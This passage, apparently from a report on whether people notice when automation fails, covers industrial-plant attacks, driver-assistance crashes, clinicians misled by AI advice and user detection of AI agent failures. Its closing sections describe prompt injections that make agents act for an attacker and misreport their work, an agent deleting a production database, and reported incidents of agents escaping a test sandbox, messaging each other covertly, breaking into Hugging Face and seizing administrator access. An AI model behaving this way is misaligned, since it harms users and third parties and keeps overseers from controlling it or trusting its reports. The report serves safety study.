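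Hewlett asked those who had noticed something whom they would tell. Most chose technicians or managers, usually because they thought the problem was a technical fault. Two chose the IT department, and nobody chose security. One asked whether the researcher was causing the problems, which was the case.

Hewlett's second experiment tested whether a warning changes this. Fifty people, about two thirds of them students, watched simulated pressure readings on a screen and opened a pump whenever the pressure rose above 80. She told half to consider cyber-attacks and told the other half that the study was about safety. At one point the pump failed to open and the screen displayed a communication failure message. At another, the screen showed high pressure while participants received emailed complaints that the local pressure was too low.

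| Number of participants who | Told to consider attacks (25) | Told the study was about safety (25) |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed the pump failure | 21 | 17 |
| Blamed an attack for it | 21 | 0 |
| Noticed the contradictory emails | 16 | 14 |
| Blamed an attack for them | 9 | 0 |

The warning had little effect on what people noticed, and the small differences could easily be due to chance. But it greatly changed how they explained what they saw. This matches the pilot experiments, in which people who had no reason to think of an attack hardly ever did.

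The experiment contained no genuine faults to compare with the attacks, so it cannot show whether the warned group had become better at telling the two apart. A pump that fails with a communication error looks like an ordinary fault, and all 21 people who called it an attack were right only because the experimenter had arranged one. Four of the 25 also reported attacks when the pressure had merely changed a lot. In signal detection terms, the warning may have lowered their criterion for reporting an attack without improving their sensitivity.

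A third attack repeated 30 seconds of pressure readings three times. Hewlett had expected people to spot the pattern, since humans are usually good at that, but only one of the 50 noticed. With a new reading every two seconds, they would have had to recognise a run of about 15 numbers while also working the pump. A simple program could find an exact repeat immediately, but neither people nor such a program would catch an attacker who avoided exact repeats.

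Experienced operators would know their plant far better than these volunteers, and might see at once that a reading was behaving oddly, but they would also have many more readings to watch. In Hewlett's second experiment, knowledge of computers did not predict who noticed the attacks, although the sample of 50 could have been too small to detect a moderate effect.

### Those who know the plant and those who know attacks

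In most plants, the knowledge needed to recognise an attack is split between two groups. Operators and process engineers know how the plant normally behaves, while security staff know how intruders behave. The security staff watch computers and networks, often from another room or another company. Darrell Eilts, chief information officer of the water utility in New Orleans, describes the result in the column with Lynn: "the people best positioned to detect the problem are structurally prevented from naming it".

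Suppose again that faults are 1,000 times as common as attacks, and that either is equally likely to produce an odd pressure reading. Suppose also that somebody logged in to the controller from outside just before the reading changed, and that such a login accompanies nearly every attack but only one fault in 5,000. The odds are then about 5 to 1 in favour of an attack. But the operator sees only the pressure and the security analyst sees only the login, so neither can work this out unless they talk to each other.

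The analyst has a similar problem, since engineers log in from outside for legitimate maintenance. Hewlett describes an earlier interview study of nine people who looked for network intrusions, which concluded that they needed to know what was normal on their own system. An alert that is worrying on one network may be routine on another. She also cites an experiment in which security experts judged individual alerts better than novices, catching more attacks with fewer false alarms, but did no better when judging a whole sequence of events.

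Asiri, Arunasalam and colleagues (2025), in *Frontline responders*, asked security professionals which signs of compromise are useful in industrial plants. A sign of compromise is data suggesting that an intruder controls, or has controlled, a system. In office computing, the signs can be fairly clear, such as a strange login or a known malicious program. In a plant, the sign may be a slight change in a sensor reading, which a failing sensor or normal variation could equally cause.

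In the first survey, 32 specialists chose the signs they thought relevant to each of four kinds of attack. Unusual traffic leaving the network was the only sign they considered useful for all four, and 28 of the 32 chose it for an attack like Stuxnet. Their choice of other signs depended heavily on the attack. An operator's screen would not show this traffic. The survey also focused on signs from information technology and left physical signs, such as odd pressures and temperatures, for later work, so it repeated the division between knowledge of information technology and knowledge of the physical process.

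In a second survey, 12 of 20 specialists considered human analysts better than automated systems at detecting anomalies, and 19 wanted to keep a person involved. These are opinions from people who work in security, and nobody measured whether the analysts do better. The specialists' answers are more useful for identifying obstacles to detection. They described poor communication between security and manufacturing teams, equipment that keeps inadequate security records, legal and organisational constraints, and so many alerts that analysts stop responding to them.

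Misreading a sign does harm whether it leads to a false alarm or a missed attack. Asiri and colleagues note that security software designed for offices can misinterpret industrial messages and trigger an unnecessary emergency shutdown. A plant manager who has lost a day's production to a false alarm has good reason to want stronger evidence next time, and some real attacks will then go unreported.

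Organisations also have reasons to call an incident a fault rather than an attack. Eilts and Lynn argue that calling it cyber-related can trigger reporting duties, worry insurers and delay the restart. Eilts adds that every investigation that never considers an attack strengthens the habit of blaming equipment. The column's evidence is that since 2018 US grid control centres have reported more than 200 complete losses of monitoring or control lasting at least 30 minutes, and the Department of Energy classed fewer than five as cyber-related.

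The 200 losses may not include any missed attacks, because the column counts any failure of electronic communication as a cyber incident, whether or not anyone meant harm. By that definition, it includes the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. Using one label for both sabotage and software faults would bring security staff into more investigations, which might be useful, but it would not help operators tell whether somebody is interfering.

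Secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to study whether operators notice attacks. Asiri and colleagues invited ten experts to interviews or group discussions, and all ten refused, mostly because they feared revealing weaknesses or breaking company rules. The researchers used anonymous surveys instead. For the same reasons, operators who have experienced an attack have rarely said publicly what they saw and what they first thought was happening.

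## Do drivers notice when driving automation fails?

Unlike plant operators, who usually can't see the process they supervise, drivers can see the road, but they have much less time to notice a failure. A water tank may take an hour to overflow, while a car at 60 mph travels 27 metres every second.

What a driver has to notice depends on how much of the driving the car does. Engineers use a scale from Level 0, no automation, to Level 5, full automation, and the important boundary for the driver is between Levels 2 and 3. A Level 2 system steers and controls the speed, but the driver has to watch the road constantly and step in whenever the system can't handle a situation. A Level 3 system monitors the road itself, and the driver has to take over when alerted (McWilliams and Ward, 2021). According to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*, the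 only Level 3 system available to US consumers was Mercedes' Drive Pilot, on certain roads in California and Nevada. Everything else on sale was Level 2 or below.

A takeover request alerts the driver when they need to act. The driver may still respond slowly or wrongly, but the car has already detected the problem. In a silent failure, the driver has to notice both the hazard and that the car won't respond to it. Often the only sign is that the car carries on as before, much as the crew of the Turkish Airlines 737 had to notice that engine power was not increasing.

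Suppose a car is approaching a stationary vehicle at 20 metres per second, about 45 mph. To stop in time, it has to start braking no later than

time before impact = speed / (2 × deceleration)

where the time is how long the car would take to reach the obstacle if it kept its speed. If the automation normally brakes gently, at 3 metres per second squared, it starts 3.3 seconds before impact. Until then, a failed system and a working one look identical. Hard braking, at 7 metres per second squared, has to start by 1.4 seconds. The driver therefore has 1.9 seconds to become suspicious, decide to act and get a foot on the brake. If the automation normally brakes later and harder, at 4.5 metres per second squared, the driver has only 0.8 seconds. A driver who brakes at the first sight of the obstacle has more time, but gives up much of the convenience of having the automation.

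Silent failures can also happen at Level 3, because the car can alert the driver to take over only if it detects a problem. These failures may be even harder to notice than at lower levels, since the driver has not been required to watch the road.

### Forty minutes of parked cars

Even drivers who are trying to watch the road miss hazards. For *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018), Eric Greenlee, Patricia DeLucia and David Newton had people watch for hazards that the automation might not handle during a 40-minute drive in a simulated automated car. They found that detection fell steeply during the drive and reactions slowed. Drivers detected 30% fewer hazards at the end than at the beginning, according to Space Daily's *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving* (2018).

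The same researchers then tested whether a more demanding monitoring task made drivers worse at spotting hazards. Sixty licensed drivers, most of them young students, rode along a straight road in fog at 60 mph. Other vehicles stood at the junctions, and the drivers had to press a button whenever one stuck out into their lane. About 1 vehicle in 19 stuck out, by about 38 centimetres, and each vehicle was visible for only a third of a second. Half of the drivers passed a vehicle every two seconds and the other half every four. For some drivers the vehicles alternated between left and right, while for others the side was random.

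In the first ten minutes, drivers noticed at best about 88% of the dangerous vehicles, according to Rice University (2019), where DeLucia works. Their accuracy fell by 7% to 21% over the whole drive, depending on the condition. Most of that drop came between the first and second ten minutes. The Air Force volunteers watching network traffic, by contrast, had held steady for half an hour. Drivers missed more vehicles when they came faster and when drivers could not predict which side to watch.

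False alarms also became rarer during the drive. Greenlee and his colleagues calculated that drivers had become less willing to report a danger (a stricter criterion) and worse at telling dangerous vehicles from safe ones (lower sensitivity). The practice drive had nearly twice the proportion of dangerous vehicles, which might explain the stricter criterion but not the lower sensitivity.

The researchers conclude that keeping watch overloaded the drivers' attention rather than bored them, since a bored driver should do better with more to do. The evidence for overload is incomplete because performance should also have declined faster in the harder conditions, and it did so on average but not by a statistically significant amount. No group drove by hand, so the experiment can't show whether people watching automation miss more than people who are driving.

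Hazards may be easier to notice in real driving than in this task because they usually stay in view for longer than a third of a second. But they may also be harder to notice because they are rarer. These drivers met one every 37 or 75 seconds, while the driver of a good Level 2 car may go for weeks without meeting one that the car can't handle. The drivers were also probably more attentive than commuters, because the researchers had taken away their phones and given them nothing else to do.

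### Looking straight at it

A driver can also see the hazard and do nothing. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor and colleagues, 2018), 106 drivers supervised highly reliable but imperfect automation across three test-track experiments. After about 30 minutes, a vehicle ahead moved out of the lane and revealed either a stationary car or a rubbish bag.

Some drivers received reminders to supervise the car, which kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Some also received explicit instructions about the system's limits and their own responsibilities. Yet 21 of 76 drivers (28%) hit the object while looking at it. Given the sample size, the true share for drivers like these could plausibly be between about 19% and 39%.

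Victor and colleagues attribute the crashes to what the drivers expected. The drivers saw the object but did not understand that they had to act. The step they missed between cue and action was judging the cue abnormal, because a stationary car ahead seems ordinary to a driver who expects their own car to brake for it.

The 28% combines drivers who hit the car with drivers who hit the bag, and running over a bag is sometimes safer than swerving around it. People on a test track may also assume that the experimenters won't let them come to harm. Both factors would make the figure too high as an estimate for real roads. But the result still shows a limit of driver-monitoring systems, because these drivers would have passed a camera check of whether they were looking ahead.

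### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives an unusually complete account of a failure the operator missed, because the vehicle recorded its own decisions and an interior camera recorded where the operator was looking.

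The vehicle was a Volvo SUV that Uber had equipped to drive itself along mapped routes. Uber was still developing the system and expected it to make mistakes, so an operator sat in the driver's seat to catch them. She had much the same task as the driver of a Level 2 car. The vehicle detected objects with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

| Seconds before impact | Automated system | Operator |
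|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Driving at 44 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian and classes her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Lidar classes her as an unknown, stationary object | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Lidar switches between "vehicle" and "unknown" several times | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Lidar classes her as a bicycle | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classes her as unknown again, partly in its lane, and plans to steer around her | Looking down |
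| 1.2 | Classes her as a bicycle in its path and holds off braking for one second | Looking down |
| About 1 | Still holding off | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and begins to slow gradually | Looking ahead |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Turns the steering wheel |

The system tracked the pedestrian for more than five seconds without recognizing that she was crossing the road. Whenever it reclassified her, it discarded the record of her previous positions, so it often treated her as stationary. Fortune (2019) quotes investigators as saying that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". More precisely, the system could predict that a pedestrian away from a crosswalk would cross, but only while it classified her as a pedestrian, which it never did.

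The system also gave the operator no warning of any of this. It detected no faults during the trip, so it reported none. When it recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, it was programmed to delay braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over, and it did not alert her until that second had passed. Uber told the NTSB that it had added the delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car swerve or brake violently when there was no need. By the formula above, a car travelling at 43 mph and braking at the system's limit of 7 metres per second squared has to start about 1.4 seconds before impact to stop in time, so it was already too late to stop when the system recognised the emergency. The operator had looked up by the time the alert sounded, but the remaining 0.2 seconds were too short for anyone to respond usefully to it.

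Uber's design switched off the Volvo's factory-installed collision warning and automatic emergency braking whenever the test system was driving. The NTSB concluded that this removed a layer of protection without fully replacing it.

The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone and had looked away from the road for long periods throughout the trip. The NTSB found that if she had been attentive, she would probably have had time to avoid the pedestrian or at least hit her at a lower speed. It named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause, and described such prolonged distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency. Uber's rules required operators to watch the road and keep their hands hovering above the wheel, which largely answers Moray and Inagaki's objection that a miss proves complacency only if there is a standard for how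 often to check. How much the automation contributed to her distraction is less clear, because one crash doesn't show what she would have done in an ordinary car.

The NTSB also listed Uber's weak risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and failure to guard against complacency as contributing factors. Uber had earlier removed the second person from each car, which gave the remaining operator more to do and left nobody to notice if she stopped watching. The camera facing the operator could have revealed the habit before the crash, but managers rarely reviewed the recordings.

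After the crash, Uber brought back the second operator, began monitoring operators' attention in real time and left Volvo's safety systems on. It also changed the software to keep an object's history when the software reclassified it. According to Fortune, Uber told the NTSB that the new software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact. If so, gentle braking, at about 2.5 metres per second squared, would have stopped the car in time even though the operator was inattentive. The four-second figure is Uber's own estimate, and its engineers already knew the details of the crash.

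### Tesla's poor-visibility warning

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a Level 2 system, so the driver is supposed to watch the road at all times. It relies on cameras alone, and sun glare, fog or dust can obscure their view. When Tesla began phasing out radar in 2021, it added software that tries to detect poor camera visibility and warn the driver. This warning is similar to a Level 3 car's takeover request, but the driver still has to watch for every other kind of problem.

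The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, is investigating whether that software works. It opened the inquiry in October 2024 after four crashes. In one of them, a 2021 Model Y running FSD struck and killed a pedestrian, according to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*. On March 18, 2026, NHTSA upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, which is a more serious stage but not a finding of a defect. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal, and gives the number of vehicles covered as 3,203,754.

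In the crashes NHTSA had reviewed, the software either did not detect that a common condition such as glare was impairing the cameras, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the impact. Tesla's answers to the agency revealed further crashes in similar conditions, in which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA is looking at six more recent incidents that may be related.

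Tesla began working on a software update on June 28, 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. It concluded that the update, if installed, "may have affected" three of the nine crashes. Newsday reported a stronger claim, that Tesla had told regulators the update would have prevented those three. Tesla did not claim in either account that the update would have made a difference in the other six. The company has also said publicly that a technique it calls direct photon counting eliminates the glare problem. When NHTSA closed the first stage of its inquiry, it noted that it did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or which vehicles had it.

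NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests on July 2, in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). In one, it asks why Tesla changed the colour of the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime in a 2024 update, and whether Tesla tested how this affected drivers' ability to recognise that they had to intervene. A driver who is watching the road, as the system requires, can hear a chime but may not see a message on the screen. The change can't explain the fatal crash, which happened in November 2023, before the update.

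Tesla may have made the alert less insistent because it gave too many false alarms. NHTSA asks separately about changes meant to reduce false detections and the needless braking they cause, and whether those changes led to more misses. It also asks for counts of hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections for the software that detects poor visibility. These counts would let the agency distinguish a change in the software's sensitivity from a change in its criterion.

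On August 5, Tesla asked for more time to answer eight of the requests, and the next day NHTSA agreed to extend their deadline to September 23 (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). The question about the colour and the chime was not among the eight, so Tesla's answer to it was due on August 12. The public may see little of any reply. Land Line found that nearly all of the 55 documents on the investigation's page were either fully redacted or Tesla's requests for redaction.

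### Who missed what

The Tempe recordings show both that the vehicle gave no useful warning and that the operator was not watching. The published evidence on the Tesla crashes covers the warnings much more than the drivers. If the car gave no alert until the last moment, we can't infer from the crash whether the driver would have noticed a timely one. The driver may still have missed the vehicle or pedestrian ahead, but NHTSA has not published evidence of where the drivers were looking. It has asked Tesla for the number and type of visibility alerts before each crash, the time between the last alert and the impact, and any available video, which would help to establish whether the warning, the driver's attention, or both failed.

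In its July letter, NHTSA suggests that the drivers "may have been unaware" that conditions had impaired the system, or that they were responsible for stepping in. A driver can see fog or low sun, but not the cameras' images. Glare that obscures a camera's image may hardly bother a driver who has the sun visor down, so the driver has no reason to suspect a problem. Thick fog may impair both the camera images and the driver's view, so the driver is a poor backup just when one is needed.

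The visibility warning could also mislead drivers when it doesn't appear. Drivers who have seen it in fog may assume that the cameras are fine whenever it is absent, much as the participants in Bowden's air traffic experiment relied on the highlights.

Drivers may also get their expectations from what the company tells them. In its letter, NHTSA lists 15 public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, and asks whether they imply more capability than the system has. In one, Musk replied to a post about FSD struggling in fog, rain and direct sunlight that it "can operate in all conditions". In another, when a user asked about texting while driving, he answered, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes". If Victor and colleagues are right that drivers crash because they expect the car to act, such statements could make crashes more likely. But correcting the statements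 might not be enough, since explicit instructions did not prevent the crashes on the test track.

A failure rate can't be calculated from nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles. NHTSA believes that gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting, and nobody has published a count of the drivers who took over in time when visibility was too poor for the cameras. The agency has asked Tesla how many miles its cars cover with FSD on, which would let it compare the number of crashes with the distance driven.

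### Drivers of an attacked car

Very few experiments have tested whether drivers notice an attack on their car, and those have been small. *A Simulator Study on Drivers’ Response and Perception Towards Vehicle Cyberattacks* had ten participants. They correctly identified an attack when it had obvious visual and auditory effects, which suggests that drivers would notice a conspicuous attack but is little evidence of whether they would notice one designed to be subtle.

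*Understanding drivers' trust after software malfunctions and cyber intrusions of digital displays* compared an obvious failure with a silent one. Thirty-eight people rode in a simulated Level 3 car that showed a ransomware demand at one point and stopped using its turn signals at another. Their trust in the car fell after the failures, and it fell more after the ransomware. The difference may be because some people never noticed the missing signals, or because they noticed but thought them less serious. The study was designed to measure trust and perceived risk, so its results can't show which explanation is right.

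Other work addresses related questions. The dissertation *Behavioral, System, and Informational Cyberattacks* reports that drivers trained to deal with attacks looked more often at the information that would reveal one. In *Human-Centric Impacts of Cyberattacks on Autonomous Vehicle User Interactions*, participants were passengers in a simulated driverless taxi and had nothing to supervise. The paper also notes that few experiments have examined how cyber incidents affect passengers' trust and sense of safety.

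To a driver, an attack that hides a stopped car from the cameras would look just like an ordinary silent failure, and the right response to either in the first two seconds is to brake. The cause matters more afterwards, because a driver who blames sun glare will probably switch the automation back on once the road turns away from the sun, and an attacker could then repeat the attack.

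## Do people notice when a machine-learning system or AI agent goes wrong?

When an AI system misreads a scan or summarises a contract incorrectly, the user usually sees no sign of the error, whereas a driver whose car fails to brake can at least see the stopped vehicle ahead. To find out whether the AI's answer is right, the user may have to redo much of the work.

An autopilot is easier to check than a machine-learning system because it has a target. If the crew has selected 144 knots, any other speed is wrong. A machine-learning system, which learns from examples how to turn inputs into outputs, often has no fixed normal output. Two good summaries of the same contract may have almost no sentences in common, so an unfamiliar answer is not a sign that the system has gone wrong.

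Wrong answers can also be as fluent as right ones. The consultancy Deloitte used a language model for a A$440,000 report to an Australian government department, and the report contained invented academic references and a made-up quotation from a court judgment. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that an academic outside the firm spotted the errors after publication.

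AI agents add a further difficulty because they may take many steps before anyone reviews their work. An AI agent is a system that takes actions, such as editing files, sending emails or buying things, towards a goal its user has set. If each step has a 1% chance of an error and the errors are independent, a task of 100 steps has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of containing at least one error. A user who reads only the closing summary has to find any errors in a text written by the agent that made them.

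### Clinicians given wrong advice

Some of the best controlled evidence comes from medicine, where researchers can use cases with a known diagnosis. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists scored 50 mammograms on a standard scale, each shown with a suggested score that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the product, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

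| Radiologists | Scored correctly when the advice was right | Scored correctly when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures allow a rough signal detection analysis, in which rejecting a wrong suggestion is a hit and rejecting a right one is a false alarm. The inexperienced radiologists rejected right suggestions 20.3% of the time and reached the correct score despite a wrong suggestion 19.8% of the time. On these numbers their d' is about zero, so they were no more likely to reject wrong suggestions than right ones. For the very experienced radiologists, with 45.5% hits and 17.7% false alarms, d' is about 0.8. The true values are probably somewhat higher, because this method doesn't count a hit when a radiologist rejected a wrong suggestion but chose a different wrong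 score.

The false-alarm rates hardly differ between the groups, so the experienced radiologists were better at telling when the product was wrong, not just more suspicious of it. They still followed it more often than not when it was wrong.

These percentages may not hold exactly in a hospital, because the experimenters supplied the suggestions, and 12 errors in 40 would be a poor record for a real product. A better product would make fewer errors, but if the results of the monitoring experiments apply here, clinicians would then be less likely to catch each one.

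Comparing right advice with wrong advice also doesn't show how the radiologists would have done alone, but a simulated study of 223 health professionals did include a baseline. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that correct AI advice made an accurate decision ten times as likely, while incorrect advice pushed accuracy significantly below the baseline. The factor of ten presumably refers to odds, since a probability above 10% can't rise tenfold. If clinicians got half the cases right unaided, ten times the odds would mean getting 91% right. The result for incorrect advice is more worrying because it means some clinicians gave up a correct answer they would have reached alone.

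People's failure to notice an AI system's errors may have little to do with AI as such. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) cites an experiment in which physicians given inaccurate advice on chest X-rays performed roughly 40% worse than those given accurate advice. It made no difference whether the advice was labelled as coming from an AI system or a human colleague.

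Less experienced physicians may benefit most from AI advice and also be the least able to notice when it is wrong. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that lists of possible diagnoses from a language model improved the performance of less experienced physicians but not of specialists. Biased output markedly reduced the improvement.

Most randomised studies of diagnostic help from language models have used written cases or structured tasks, as *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out. A doctor with a patient in the room has less time to examine a suggestion, but can get evidence independent of the AI by asking the patient another question. It is hard to say which difference matters more.

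### Findings left out

An omission, unlike a wrong suggestion, gives the clinician nothing to disagree with. Shin wrote 64 artificial radiology scenarios, each containing a lung nodule and a separate, dangerous finding such as a collapsed lung. When he asked four language models to report everything clinically significant, they mentioned the dangerous finding almost every time. When he asked instead for a detailed work-up of the nodule, two mentioned the dangerous finding in fewer than 10% of cases and the other two in about half.

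Such an answer may be correct in everything it says about the nodule, so a doctor who reads only the answer has no sign that anything is missing. Looking at the scan as well may not help if the doctor is also thinking about nodules. In an experiment that Shin cites, 83% of radiologists searching a chest scan for nodules failed to report a matchbox-sized picture of a gorilla. The doctor and the model may then miss the same thing for similar reasons, which makes the doctor a weaker safeguard than an independent second reader.

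Shin worked alone, built the scenarios from templates and used other language models to judge the answers. One leading model he tested mostly kept reporting the danger, so the problem may vary greatly from model to model.

### Slow decline

Model drift, or declining accuracy over time, can begin when a system's inputs change. For example, a hospital might buy a new scanner whose images differ slightly from those the model was trained on. The model's answers would look like its earlier ones, but more of them would be wrong.

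If a system's error rate doubles from 5% to 10%, a user who carefully checks 20 answers a week will find an average of two errors a week instead of one. But in about 39% of weeks after the change, the user will still find no more than one. To have an 80% chance of noticing the doubling, with only a 5% risk of a false alarm, the user would need to check about 150 answers, which would take more than seven weeks. Each check also requires knowing the right answer, which may take months to learn for a medical scan.

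An agent's behaviour can also drift because of what its users tell it. Wang and colleagues describe an agent, running on Anthropic's model Claude, that managed an office vending business for three weeks. Customers kept persuading it to cut prices and give goods away, until the business went broke. A supervisor reading one conversation might have seen a small act of generosity, but would have found the weekly accounts much harder to explain away.

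### Agents that work for an attacker

In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system reads, such as a web page, an email or a job applicant's CV. The system may then follow these instructions alongside or instead of the user's.

The attacker can also control what the agent tells the user about its actions. In one example from *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), a user asks a shopping assistant to post a five-star review. Hidden instructions direct the assistant to post a one-star review and say it posted the five-star one. If the user relies on the assistant's report, this is a falsified-data attack like Stuxnet, and the user can discover it only by checking the review.

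*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai et al., 2026) tested whether people notice attacks on AI agents. The researchers recruited 303 people online, most of them frequent users of AI, and gave each person three tasks to complete with the help of an agent that the researchers had manipulated. In one task, a hidden note in a CV changed how the agent ranked job candidates. In another, an AI travel agent inflated one company's prices to steer the user towards a competitor. The researchers did not tell participants that the study was about security. Afterwards they asked participants whether they had noticed anything unusual or questionable, and counted "unsure" as noticing.

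| Warning shown to participants | Tasks in which they noticed something |
|---|---|
| A disclaimer at the start | 8.6% |
| A reminder beside every reply | 20.0% |
| An alert that interrupted the task | 25.0% |

The abstract gives 8.6% as a share of participants, but the figure only fits the data as a share of tasks. The disclaimer group had 183 people, and 8.6% of them would be 15.7 people, whereas 47 of their 549 tasks is 8.6%. (Elsewhere, the paper puts about 100 people in each group, which doesn't fit these results.) Li and colleagues list 85 of the 303 participants, or 28%, as having perceived an attack, presumably in at least one of their three tasks. The 8.6% figure therefore understates how many people noticed an attack, though 28% is still low given that each person faced three.

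Li and colleagues report that only 2.7% of participants correctly identified the attack, although in one place they give the same figure for those who noticed anything at all. Like the pilots and plant operators, some participants sensed that something was wrong but couldn't say what.

Participants also missed attacks that they could have caught easily. With only the disclaimer, they noticed a problem in 6.3% of the cover-letter tasks, where they just had to read the letter, and in 7.9% of the travel tasks, where they had to compare prices. The interrupting alert raised these rates to 40% and 15%. Ease of checking seems to have helped only when the alert prompted people to check.

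Every task contained an attack, so the study can't provide a false-alarm rate. As in Hewlett's experiment, the warnings may have made people more willing to report a problem without making them better at recognising one.

Li and colleagues also report that technical professionals noticed less than other users, which they call the expert's paradox. In the disclaimer group, professionals noticed something in 6.8% of tasks (14 of 207) and other users in 9.6% (33 of 342), a difference that chance could easily produce. It is safer to conclude that technical knowledge gave no visible advantage. People who had said beforehand that they often double-checked AI output also noticed attacks at almost exactly the same rate as those who had not.

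People who distrusted the agent's answers during the task were more likely to notice a problem (23% against 7%). But noticing a problem would itself lower a person's trust, so this doesn't show that distrust makes people more observant.

### What 695 incidents count

Experiments can only cover the failures that researchers think of. To see what goes wrong in real use, Wang and colleagues used two public databases of AI incidents, which draw mostly on news reports and held 3,754 records on June 17, 2026. They searched for 98 named products, the tag "agentic" and titles containing "agent" or "bot". After removing duplicates, they read the sources behind 950 records and kept 695. They excluded the other 255, for example because nothing had failed or because the failure did not involve people using or encountering the system.

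They sorted these into 12 kinds of failure, and one incident could belong to several. They found that in 152 of the 695 incidents, nobody noticed an error before it affected later actions or other people. The Deloitte report is one of these. In another, Lovable, a tool that builds software from a user's description, wrote a login check that let in the people it should have blocked and blocked those it should have let in. More than 170 applications went live with the flaw, and one exposed the records of 18,697 users.

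The share of incidents with this label, 152 of 695 (22%), is not the rate at which people miss failures, because the databases, like accident reports, leave out most of the failures that users caught in time. Suppose that users catch 900 failures out of 1,000, and that journalists report 5 of those and 20 of the 100 that users missed. The miss rate in the database would then be 80%, when the true rate is 10%. Failures that nobody ever discovers are also missing from the database, which pushes its miss rate down. The sources for the other 543 incidents didn't support the label, so those incidents can't be counted as failures that users noticed.

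The word "agent" is also broad here. In 453 of the incidents, a person was involved at each step, as in a conversation with a chatbot or a smart speaker. This group accounts for 114 of the 152 undetected errors, and systems that acted more independently account for the other 38. Wang and colleagues draw no conclusion from the difference. It doesn't show that people are better at noticing the mistakes of independent agents, because an outsider can find a fabricated quotation in a published report but seldom gets to see an agent's intermediate steps.

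In another 60 incidents, people could see the failure but had no real chance to stop it, and 54 of these involved the more independent systems. One coding agent deleted a company's production database and its backups in about nine seconds, so better detection by the user would have made no difference.

### Who found the incidents of 2026

The table lists incidents from 2026 that a company or Wang and colleagues have described. Blank cells mark details they don't give. The four best documented incidents involved agents at OpenAI. Their dates come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report published with it.

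| Incident | When it happened | When the developer learned of it | Who found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents in training leave each other messages and reach the internet without permission | May 12–26 | Late May | A team at OpenAI |
| OpenAI agents take control of an internal software service | June 26 – July 4 | June 27 in part, July 5 more fully | OpenAI's monitoring and responders |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 20 | Hugging Face found the break-in, and OpenAI traced it to its agents |
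| OpenAI agents gain administrator access to a research cluster | July 19 | July 19 | OpenAI's monitoring |
| An agent deletes more than 200 emails | | | Its user, who was watching |
| An agent reportedly deletes a folder of family photographs | | | Its user, afterwards |
| A financial firm's agent hands over 45,000 customer records | | | |

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other organisations. In July, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities in an environment it believed was isolated. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face's systems, apparently looking for material that would help them pass the test.

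The break-in was an attack from Hugging Face's perspective and a malfunction from OpenAI's, so neither company could diagnose it alone. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, Hugging Face correctly said that autonomous AI agents had carried out the break-in, but it didn't know whose model they were using. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data.

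On July 19, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on the company's systems, but at first nothing linked it to Hugging Face. A day later, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had collected. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them and said its own investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server. This was nine days after the first intrusion.

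Hugging Face was much quicker. It ended the attack two days after detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing the Wall Street Journal. If the attack ended on July 13, Hugging Face must have detected it almost as soon as it began. But the attack was easier for Hugging Face to notice, because the agents didn't belong in its systems. OpenAI expected its agents to be hacking, so it had to notice that they were doing it somewhere they shouldn't.

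OpenAI had also seen earlier signs. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using the unauthorised message board and noticed agents reaching the internet when they shouldn't have. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to agents in the same hacking test. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On July 5, after the agents crashed the software service, responders discovered that the agents had taken control of it. OpenAI closed the gaps it knew about and resumed testing on July 7.

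So people noticed the problem three times without understanding what it was. According to OpenAI's technical report, those leading the July 5 response didn't know about the message board or understand why it mattered. Industrial plants have the same weakness when engineers see only the pressure readings while security staff see only the login. In the report, OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have led to a faster response.

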